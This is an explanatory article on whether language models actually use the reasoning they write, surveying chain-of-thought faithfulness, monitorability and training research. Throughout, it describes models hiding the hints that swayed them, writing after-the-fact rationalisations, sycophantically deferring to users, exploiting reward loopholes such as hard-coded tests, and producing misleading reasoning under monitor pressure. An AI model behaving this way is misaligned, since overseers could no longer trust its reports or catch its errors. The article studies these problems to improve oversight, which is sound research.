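# Training language models to use the reasoning they write, and how this differs from making reasoning readable

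## What does it mean for a model to use the reasoning it writes?

A large language model is a program that continues text. When asked a question, many current models write intermediate working before they answer. People call this working a chain of thought, a scratchpad or a reasoning trace. Here, "written reasoning" means everything a model produces between reading the question and giving its final answer.

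People who oversee AI systems read the reasoning a model writes, or have a second model read it, hoping to learn how the model reached its answer. This works only if the answer came from that reasoning, and a model may write clear reasoning but reach its answer some other way. Training can therefore aim to make the reasoning readable or to make the answers depend on it, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

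The practice began as a way to get better answers. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) taught models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Some models saw only sums and results. Others saw the long addition written out. For 29 + 57, they saw a line recording that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then a line for the tens, then the answer, 86. Beyond a certain size, the models with this "scratchpad" learned the task, and the larger ones could partly extend it to sums of nine and ten digits. Models without it failed even at the largest size. Nye and colleagues meant the scratchpad as a place for the model to store intermediate results and look back at them. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on reproducing example texts.

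In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got similar behaviour without training, by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. On math word problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a very large Google model, above the previous best result. Two of their side experiments help show whether the working made a difference. In one, the prompt called for a row of dots in place of the working, and in the other, the working came after the answer. In both, accuracy was about the same as without any working. Wei and colleagues claimed only that the text suggests how a model might have reached its answer, and left open what the model had computed.

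### Two routes to the answer

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step, it runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. By the time the model reaches its answer, the text contains both the question and the reasoning, and the layers can use either.

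Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, write this as a product. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer,

$$P(y,z \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,z).$$

The model samples its reasoning given the question $x$, then samples its answer given both. The difficulty is that the answer still depends on $x$ in the second step, so the question can influence the answer directly as well as through the written reasoning. The direct path is any influence of the question on the answer that doesn't pass through the written reasoning.

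The direct path is limited because information only moves up through the layers within one run. The model can get a late result back to an early layer only by writing it as a token and reading it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text, which then serves as working memory. Adding three small numbers probably takes far too few steps to require this.

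A model asked for 17 + 25 + 38 writes "17 + 25 = 42" and then answers 80. It may have added 38 to the 42 it wrote. Or it may have got 80 from the three numbers in the question, and written the line because worked sums in its training data look like that. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that reasoning that comes before an answer need not have caused it. The text is the same in both cases, so reading it more closely won't show which happened.

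An intervention, a deliberate change made to see what else changes, can help show whether the model uses its first line. If we stop the model after that line, change 42 to 52, and let it continue, a model that uses the line will add 38 to 52 and answer 90, while one that ignores it will answer 80. Early answering is a cruder intervention that cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. If the model still answers 80 without the line, it didn't need the line.

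Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, ran experiments of this sort on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and found both kinds of behaviour. On math word problems, replacing numbers in the reasoning with random ones cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%. On sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the same change cut accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, but adding a wrong suggestion to the instructions while leaving the reasoning unchanged cut it to 22.8%. So for long addition, the model wrote out digit-by-digit working but drew its answer largely from elsewhere.

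An answer of 90 in the altered sum is good evidence that the model used the line. An answer of 80 is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the model may have read the 52 and corrected the mistake. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in correct working, discarded everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, gave a wrong final answer 3.9% of the time on math word problems and 40.9% of the time on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. In the other continuations it recovered, sometimes silently and sometimes with an explicit correction, but how many fell into each group depended heavily on the instructions Jia and Mu gave to the model that classified them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a further check that removes the question and leaves only the corrupted reasoning.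 Correct answers still appeared, especially from larger models. This is possible because "17 + 25 = 52" still contains everything a model needs to redo the step.

A model can also use some lines of its reasoning and not others. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply with written working, then changed single numbers in that working. Changing a carry from 2 to 4 turned its result for 8493 × 7 from 59451 into 59471, as expected if the model uses the carries it writes. But when the multiplier was 1, changing a carry altered the next digit without changing the final product. The model had apparently learned to copy the other number as its answer without using the working.

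### What a reader can see, and what a reader can't

Legibility is how well a person or another model can follow and check the written reasoning. Wrong reasoning can be legible, since "17 + 25 = 52" is as easy to follow and check as "17 + 25 = 42". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Reasoning can score high even if it is confused or contains no information about the final answer.

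Sufficiency means that a reader could recover the answer from the written reasoning alone. If the question asks for 17 + 25 + 38, the line "17 + 25 = 42" is not sufficient because it leaves out the 38. Adding "42 + 38 = 80" makes the reasoning sufficient, but it does so by stating the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, therefore delete the answer and then check whether a second model reaches the same result with and without seeing the question.

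Causal dependence is how much the answer changes when the written reasoning changes and the question stays the same. It distinguishes the model that answers 90 from the model that answers 80. A model can depend on reasoning that isn't sufficient to produce the answer. For example, a model that takes 42 from its written line and 38 from the question depends on the line, but the line alone doesn't give the answer. Reasoning can also be sufficient without the answer depending on it, as when a model writes out the full working for a result it already had.

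*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) expresses these ideas in terms of information, with $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the reasoning and $A$ for the answer. Reasoning is sufficient when $H(A \mid C)$ is low, meaning that the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer. A separate condition, completeness, holds when $I(P;A \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known. When completeness fails, something in the prompt has reached the answer by the direct path. Transcripts are enough to estimate both quantities, but testing causal dependence requires changing the reasoning and observing the answer. An open direct path can be harmless, as in the one-line sum, where it carries only the 38.

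Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model internally adds 38 and 17, then adds 25, but writes "17 + 25 = 42". The written line is correct and readable, but it describes a different calculation. Emmons and colleagues hold that faithfulness can't currently be measured directly, because nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough. Researchers use stand-ins, such as causal dependence, so a figure for "faithfulness" means little unless the reader knows which stand-in was used.

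### The hint test

Another proxy dates back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which added text to the prompt that favoured a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted markedly towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it.

Since then, researchers have followed roughly the same procedure. They ask a model a question without a hint and record its answer, then ask again with a suggested answer attached. Jia, Benton and Easley use "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number. When the model changes its answer to the suggested one, researchers check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint, usually with a language model as judge. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Jia, Benton and Easley found that the reasoning acknowledged the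 hint in 89.4% of such cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, both open models.

Suppose the professor in the running example guesses 90, and the model writes "17 + 25 = 52, 52 + 38 = 90" without mentioning the professor. If the model settled on 90 first and then wrote the line to reach it, the line is a rationalisation, which means written reasoning produced to fit an answer the model already had. The earlier test might not expose this, because the model may well answer 80 when 52 is changed back to 42. Its working would then be legible, sufficient and used, but a reader would still not learn where the 52 came from.

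Some answers match the hint by luck, and a careful count has to allow for them. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, do it as follows. Let $p_1$ be the rate of the hinted answer with the hint present and $p_0$ the rate without it. Then

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

is a lower bound on the share of hint-matching answers that the hint must have swayed, on the assumption that luck delivers no more of them with the hint than without it. To take invented numbers, if 90 comes up in 5 runs of 100 without the professor and in 50 of 100 with him, at least 45 of those 50, or 90%, owe something to him. If the reasoning acknowledges him in only 9 of the 50, it does so at a fifth of the rate it should. The calculation can't say which individual runs he swayed.

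Monitorability is how well an outside monitor can detect a stated kind of behaviour from the written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues use a definition by Guan and colleagues, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". A monitorability score applies only to a particular monitor and a particular behaviour. For example, the line "17 + 25 = 52" is enough for a monitor looking for arithmetic slips, but it gives no evidence to one looking for answers swayed by professors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, add that a monitor should have to beat a simple baseline on cases it hasn't seen, and that evidence of faithfulness doesn't replace that comparison.

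### Readable or not, used or not

Legibility and causal dependence can come apart in both directions, which gives four combinations.

| Written reasoning | In the sum | What an overseer gains or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and used | "17 + 25 = 42"; with 52 in its place the model answers 90 | The overseer can check a step that shaped the answer, though other influences may be missing from the text. |
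| Readable, not used | The same line; the model answers 80 whichever number stands there | The overseer gets a plausible account, and checking it doesn't check how the model got its answer. |
| Unreadable, used | A private code for 42; with the code for 52 the model answers 90 | The overseer can find out that the text matters but not what it contributes. |
| Unreadable, not used | Gibberish; the model answers 80 whatever replaces it | The overseer learns nothing from the text and has to judge the answer by itself. |

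GPT-3.5 wrote readable working for long additions but didn't use it. Zhu and colleagues come close to showing the reverse, a model using working that people can't read. They deleted every token that was neither a number nor a symbol from their multiplication examples, which made the working unreadable by their own account, and fine-tuned models on what remained. Accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes improved. They then replaced the digits of intermediate results with special tokens that each represented a whole number as a vector, and accuracy on multiplication barely changed. Because the models learned these formats from examples, the experiment shows that such reasoning can work, but not whether a model would develop it unprompted.

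### What the training signal can see

Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples teaches a model to write reasoning, but the examples don't always require the model to use it. Suppose all the examples are correct sums. After "17 + 25 = 42", a model that reads the 42 and a model that recomputes everything from the question predict the same next tokens, so they score the same. If the model can't do the sum without the written line, as with the long additions in Nye and colleagues' experiment, training also favors using the line.

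Outcome-reward training, often called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), doesn't use the example texts. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks each final answer, and the update makes the successful attempts more probable. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is 1 if the checker finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Every response ending in 80 earns a reward of 1, whether the line above it contains 42, 52 or a row of dots. Korbak and colleagues note that this training puts pressure on the written reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning contributes to a rewarded answer. That pressure favours using the line when the model needs it to reach 80, but if the model can already reach 80 without the line, the reward is the same whether or not the model uses it.

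The same textbook contrasts this with a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. It would penalize "17 + 25 = 52". But it too depends only on the text, so a model that writes 42 and then doesn't use it would still receive the full reward.

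## What does training for readability achieve, and what does it leave open?

Several newer methods replace the step-by-step checker of a process reward with a reader, usually a second language model. They reward written reasoning for how well the reader can use it in a task, such as judging whether a solution is correct or predicting how the model would answer a slightly different question. In principle, a model could earn more reward by writing a better report without changing how it computes its answers.

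### Solutions that a smaller model can check

The earliest of these methods comes from OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems without the game, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the model wrote longer and longer solutions, worked each problem in several ways, and late in training wrote largely unintelligible text, though its answers were still correct. Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions before this training, but became slower and less accurate as it went on, most of all on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

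As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues propose a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In each round, they first train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it scores correct ones above incorrect ones. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the prover to convince the verifier, with correct solutions under a "helpful" prompt and with wrong solutions under a "sneaky" prompt. Both models start afresh in the next round, but the verifier now also trains on solutions from earlier provers, including sneaky ones.

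For each problem the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let $V'$ be a solution's verifier score minus the batch average. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sneaky prover might answer the earlier sum with "17 + 25 = 52, 52 + 38 = 90". If the verifier scores this above the batch average, the prover earns a positive reward, and solutions like this then enter the next verifier's training data labeled "incorrect". A different reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot errors.

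Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors, and the errors became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. After the first round, verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed. The helpful prover's accuracy rose, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of its answers were correct. It was still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The contractors also got worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, but that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

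How legible the prover's solutions become depends on how weak the verifier is relative to the prover. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was again poor, perhaps because the sneaky prover could anticipate the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed the problems at both extremes.

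The reward doesn't depend on how the prover found its answer, because the verifier's score and the correctness check use only the question and the finished text. A prover that got 80 straight from the question and then wrote a tidy derivation would get the same reward as one that reached 80 by writing the derivation. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, defining a legible solution as one that a reader can verify "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". They also suggest having one model reason for accuracy and a second turn that reasoning into a readable justification. The second model's text could be perfectly checkable even though the answer was already fixed before it started writing.

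In their main experiments, Kirchner and colleagues didn't alter a solution partway through to see whether the answer changed. The legibility tax is weak evidence that the text mattered, since restricting text that doesn't affect the answer shouldn't lower accuracy. But they think the helpful prover's accuracy may have fallen late in each round because it shared weights with the sneaky prover.

### Reasoning from which a reader can predict other answers

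By checking a solution, an overseer can confirm that 80 is right, but not whether the model would have answered 90 if a professor had suggested it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps answer counterfactual questions like this.

They run the model on a question with a hint attached and again without the hint. A second model, the simulator, receives the hinted question along with the reasoning and answer, and has to predict what the model answered without the hint. If the reasoning reads "the professor guessed 90, so I'll go with 90", the simulator can infer that the answer would otherwise have been different. Hase and Potts use only questions with two options, so "different" settles which one. Writing $x, z, y$ for the hinted question, reasoning and answer, and $x', y'$ for the question and answer without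 the hint, the reasoning passes when

$$\mathbf{1}[\,g(x, z, y, x') = y'\,] = 1,$$

where $g$ is the simulator's prediction. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, and training gives more or less weight to an example depending on whether the reasoning helped or misled it.

When the reasoning fails, the model is instructed to rewrite it and state the hint's influence explicitly. It makes up to ten attempts, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the passing combinations of reasoning and answer more probable and the failing ones less probable. Training with rewrites reached a score in two hours that plain reinforcement learning, which has the model generate many attempts and rewards the ones that pass, needed more than ten hours to reach. It also carried over better to unfamiliar hints.

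The score is the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects that a hint swayed the answer and how often it correctly recognizes that no hint did. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On SNLI, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Prompting alone did much less. On general-knowledge questions, the best of several prompts, one of which described the test, left the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B 25 points behind its trained version.

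Hase and Potts also tried altered questions without hints, for example with "most" changed to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points at best. On two of the four sets, accuracy improved just as it did when the simulator couldn't see the reasoning. The model's answers had become more predictable, so it got the reward without writing a better report.

With hints, by contrast, a simulator that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the text. Hase and Potts say that a trained model may still defer to professors as much as it used to. In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b argued that the act was minor and answered "No". After training, it argued that the act was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response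 to align with your perspective", and again answered "No".

That sentence might accurately report a decision the model had already made. In the rewritten training examples it does, because the answer existed before the reasoning that now precedes it. But a model trained on many such examples may also come to rely on the sentence, since it predicts the next few words very well. Deleting the sentence and letting the model answer from the remaining argument would help show whether the model relies on it. If the model then answered "Yes", the sentence was deciding the answer. The main experiments can't settle this because they change the question and leave the reasoning alone.

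### The same behaviour with and without a report

An earlier experiment more cleanly separates what a model does from what it reports, because three versions of one model ended up doing the same thing. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by a route its trainers didn't intend. Before the model learns to exploit such routes, their method, verbalisation fine-tuning, trains it to mention them.

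The researchers worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model, on multiple-choice exam questions. They looked for questions where a hint changed the model's answer but its reasoning didn't mention the hint. Claude 4 Sonnet then lightly edited the reasoning the model had written when it wasn't given the hint, so that the text acknowledged the hint and ended on the hinted answer. The model learned to reproduce these edited texts. This stage used only two kinds of hint.

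Turpin and colleagues then trained the prepared model with reinforcement learning, using a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. The remaining questions had no hint, and the model was rewarded for answering correctly. For comparison, the researchers gave the same training to an unprepared model and to one they had first trained to ignore hints. The table gives results after reinforcement learning, averaged over the hints not used in the preparation.

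| Preparation | Answers that follow the hint | Of those, reasoning mentions the hint | All answers that follow it without a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to mention hints | over 99% | 94% | 6% |
| None | over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore hints | over 99% | 1% | 99% |

All three models follow the hint almost every time, and only one usually mentions it. Before reinforcement learning, training a model to ignore hints looked like the better choice, because 2.5% of that model's answers followed a hint without mentioning it, compared with 6% for the model trained to mention hints. Reinforcement learning with the flawed reward then completely undid the training to ignore hints.

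The reward in this second stage depended only on the final letter, yet the prepared model's rate of mentioning hints rose from 43% to 94% during training. Turpin and colleagues interpret this as support for their hypothesis that a model that already mentions hints will more easily learn to exploit them through its written reasoning. If so, the mention was helping to produce the rewarded answer. But fine-tuning had also taught the model to write the mention and the hinted answer together, so making the answer more probable may have made the mention more probable too, even if the answer didn't depend on it. The rates in the table fit both explanations. Distinguishing them would require removing the mention from the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

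The reinforcement learning used the hints in the table, though the preparation had not, so the 94% wasn't measured on hints that were new to the model. Hase and Potts later found, on their own measure, a gain of 27 points from their method and 5 from verbalisation fine-tuning.

### Paying for agreement between the text and the answer

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to sway a model by adding text to the question: a hint, relevant evidence, pressure to do badly on a test, or an incentive to deceive. One of their training recipes uses reinforcement learning, with a fixed language model making two separate judgements. The first, based only on the final answer, is whether it is the one the added text pushed towards. The second, based only on the reasoning, is whether it cites the added text as a reason and commits to that outcome. The trained model gets 4 points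 if both judgements are yes, loses 2 if they disagree, and gets 0 if both are no.

This reward ties the text to the answer more tightly than a reward for readable prose would, because a model that writes "I'll go with the professor" and then answers 80 instead of the professor's 90 loses points. But the text can agree with the answer without the answer depending on it. The reward also never involves a run without the professor, so a model that would have answered 90 anyway can earn the 4 points by crediting him. Because yielding openly earns 4 points and resisting earns none, the reward can change what the model does as well as what it writes.

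The other two recipes use a copy of the model that receives extra instructions to explain how it used or rejected the added text. The trained model learns to write the same way without those instructions. In one recipe it learns to reproduce the copy's texts, and in the other it writes its own and learns from the probabilities the copy assigns to each token. In the second of these, Fu and colleagues leave the final answer out of the training signal, so they train the report directly and the answer changes only as a side effect.

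To measure the results, they worked out how far luck can distort the count of detected cases. Recall the invented numbers from the hint test, where 50 answers match the professor's guess, he must have swayed at least 45 of them, and the reasoning mentions him in 9. If all 9 mentions fall among the 45 swayed answers, the reader detects 20% of them. If 5 mentions fall on the 5 lucky answers, only 4 remain for the other 45, or about 9%. In general, with $T$ for the share of matching answers in which the monitor detects the hint and $R$ for the minimum share swayed, the true detection rate $r$ satisfies

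$$\max\left(0, \frac{T + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{T}{R}\right).$$

Fu and colleagues multiply each end of this range by the share of non-matching answers that the monitor correctly clears, which gives an upper and a lower score. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B on twelve tasks, each with three monitors. The upper score rose in all 27 combinations of recipe, model and monitor, and the lower score in 26. The gains varied widely in size. One gain for Qwen3.5-9B was 0.01 points on a 100-point scale. With reinforcement learning and gpt-oss-120b as the monitor, Mistral's upper score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 and its lower score from 36.6 to 61.6. On one task, the upper score rose by 12 points while the lower one fell by 6, so whether training appears to have worked can depend on which score is used.

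In one example from Fu and colleagues, a product manager has to promote an app that is marketed as private but collects user data, and the added text warns that downloads may suffer without a privacy pitch. Qwen3.5-9B promoted privacy both before and after training. Before training, it claimed in its reasoning to refuse the deception, and the three monitors detected the added text's influence in only one of twelve judgements. After training with any of the three recipes, it cited the pressure in its reasoning, and the monitors detected the influence in all twelve. Fu and colleagues distinguish disclosing an influence in the reasoning from depending on that reasoning, and state that their gains don't establish better faithfulness.

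### A reward that swaps the reasoning

One method does involve a test of use, though its inventors present it as a way to help monitors. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward the mutual information between reasoning and answer once the question is known, which is how much the reasoning narrows down the answer beyond what the question already does. The model makes 16 attempts at a question $x$. For attempt $i$, with reasoning $z_i$ and answer $y_i$, the estimate is

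$$\hat{I}_i = \log P(y_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} P(y_i \mid z_k, x).$$

The first term is the probability of the answer after the model's own reasoning. The second is the average probability of that answer after the reasoning from each of the 16 attempts. If one attempt at the sum ends in 90, and 90 has probability 0.9 after that attempt's reasoning but averages 0.3 across all 16, the estimate is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the model ignores what it writes, swapping the reasoning changes nothing and the estimate is zero. The estimate is also zero if all 16 attempts' reasoning makes 80 equally likely, so a low value on an easy question doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning.

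Changing the reasoning while keeping the question fixed is an intervention on the reasoning, so a model can't get the reward by improving a report that doesn't affect its answer. But it can get the reward by picking an answer early, writing it down and copying it at the end, because swapping the text will then change the answer. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that after-the-fact explanations and excerpts of the output can also create mutual information. Because they swap whole texts, their estimate can't show which steps mattered, or whether anything besides a stated conclusion did.

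Anwar and colleagues tested for copying by training gpt-oss-120b on difficult science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of the reasoning texts contained the answer at least twice. Under a prompt stating that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the figure rose to 55.1%, and the information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. They don't consider the change in the estimate meaningful, and a judge model labelled only 0.9% of the texts as deliberate gaming. But the estimate rose by about a quarter, and copying weakens the link between text and reasoning whether or not it is deliberate. A second prompt, which described the estimator in detail, led to repeated answers in 26.0% of texts. With the same prompt but a reward only for correct answers, the figure was 2.0%, so the information reward seems to encourage copying when the prompt describes it.

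The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained on three tasks with loopholes. In a coding task, a program could pass by hard-coding the results of two visible tests. In a maths task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean, and even an empty statement passed if it compiled. On maths and Lean, rewarding only the task score was enough to make the written reasoning misleading. The models wrote what looked like honest working, with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor that read the reasoning made that reasoning more misleading on all three tasks, and the information estimate fell further.

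With the information reward added, the coding model gradually stopped exploiting the loophole and the maths model never started. On Lean, the model exploited it less often but didn't stop. The reward therefore changed the answers as well as the reports, so it is hard to tell how much of the monitor's better accuracy came from more honest text and how much from less exploitation.

### Readable text that does little, and unreadable text that may do more

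These runs also show how little one can learn from a legibility score. Anwar and colleagues graded the final models with the 0-to-4 legibility scale from Emmons and colleagues and its companion coverage scale, which rates how fully the reasoning includes what is needed to reach the answer. Legibility was at least 3.9 for every reward on every task, while coverage varied widely.

| Reward | Coverage, coding | Coverage, maths | Coverage, Lean |
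|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Task and monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

On Lean, the models trained without the information reward wrote almost perfectly readable text that left out most of what a reader needed. The maths results are more troubling because adding the monitor's reward raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3 even though the answers depended less on the text and the monitor was wrong more often. Legibility barely changed, and a reader going by the coverage score would have thought the reasoning had improved. Ordinary training produced the readable but unused text described earlier, without any instruction to mislead.

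The evidence that models can use reasoning that people find hard to read is less complete. The model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness reached high accuracy while writing solutions that people struggled to follow. The extra text may well have helped, since solving a problem several ways can catch mistakes. But unreadable text can also have no effect on a model's answer, and they didn't alter the text to check whether it had one. The multiplication models that Zhu and colleagues trained on stripped-down notation remain the better evidence.

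How legible a model's reasoning stays during training therefore doesn't show whether the model still uses it. Kirchner and colleagues give another reason to keep the two goals separate. They warn that any training pressure on the reasoning might limit a model's accuracy and encourage it to hide its intent, which is partly why they favour having a separate model rewrite the finished reasoning for readers. The first model could still use its original reasoning to reach an answer, but an overseer who saw only the rewrite would be reading text that the answer can't depend on.

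### When an accurate report is enough

An accurate report of a model's reasoning is useful to an overseer whether or not the model used it to reach the answer. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how its author found it, and Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings a correct answer matters more than an understanding of how the model reached it. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, a reader of the prepared model's reasoning would have learned of the hint in 94% of the cases where it mattered. It wouldn't matter to that reader whether the mention helped cause the answer.

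This seems right for proofs, at least where the reader can check every step. It's less certain for a model's reports about what influenced it, because the reader can't check a claim like "the professor didn't sway me" by reading it. Someone must first show that such reports are accurate by running the model with and without the hint. An overseer then relies on the reports also being accurate for influences nobody has tested, and after later training.

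The gains from training carry over to some new influences. Training on hinted general-knowledge questions raised the simulator's score for gpt-oss-20b by 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions. Hase and Potts also found large gains for hints that weren't in the training data, provided the hints pushed towards an answer. But they saw no transfer between hinted questions and questions they had altered in other ways.

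If a model's answer doesn't depend on its report, any new pressure on the text in later training can make the report less truthful, because the model can change it without losing any reward for its answers. Anwar and colleagues' monitor reward had roughly this effect, as the models learned to satisfy the monitor while also using the loophole. Making the answer depend on the report makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because a model can draw its answer from text that omits an influence, as with the line "17 + 25 = 52" and the unmentioned professor.

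Even without any later training, a gain in readability for one kind of influence can fail to carry over to a similar kind. Hase and Potts tried hints that argued against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking one option as incorrect. These changed Qwen3-235B-A22B's answer 18% of the time, nearly as often as hints in favour of one did (22%). Training raised the simulator's score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against. An overseer who had confirmed that the model admits to following a professor's suggestion would therefore have had little reason to expect it to admit that a comment had ruled an option out.

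## How can one test whether a written step did any work?

Researchers test whether an answer depended on the written reasoning by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Most change the text, while others change the model's internal activity, its weights or the question. These changes test different claims, and some "faithfulness" scores don't measure whether the model used the text.

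### Cutting, spoiling and rewording the text

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran four tests that set the pattern for later tests. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters, which answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions and wrote 100 samples of reasoning for each question. Most samples were three to six sentences long.

For early answering, they cut each text before the first sentence and after every sentence, and made the model answer at once. For each fraction of the text kept, they plotted how often this answer matched the one given after the full text. Their score is the area above that curve. It is 0 if no cut changes the answer, and it grows with the amount of text the model needs to reach its final answer.

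Another model inserted a mistake by rewriting one sentence of the reasoning. The original model then wrote the rest of the reasoning from that point and answered. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%. The model then computed 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. A changed answer is evidence that the model used the altered sentence. The score is again the area above the curve.

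| Task | Early answering | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
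| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. The gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on the reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the scores for dependence were the second highest, so text can change an answer without making it more likely to be right.

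The other two tests check for benefits that a reader of the text wouldn't see. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to check whether the model was using the extra tokens for computation it didn't write down. A rise in accuracy would have suggested that it was, but accuracy didn't rise. They also had a model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. If the exact wording had carried hidden information, accuracy should have fallen, but it stayed about the same.

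To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues counted how often a model's answer after reasoning differed from its answer without any. On seven of the eight tasks, the two answers differed more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for the 175-billion-parameter one. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, whose difficulty they could control, the answers differed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. A model seems to depend on its reasoning most when a task is hard for it but still solvable.

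### The same tests on reasoning models

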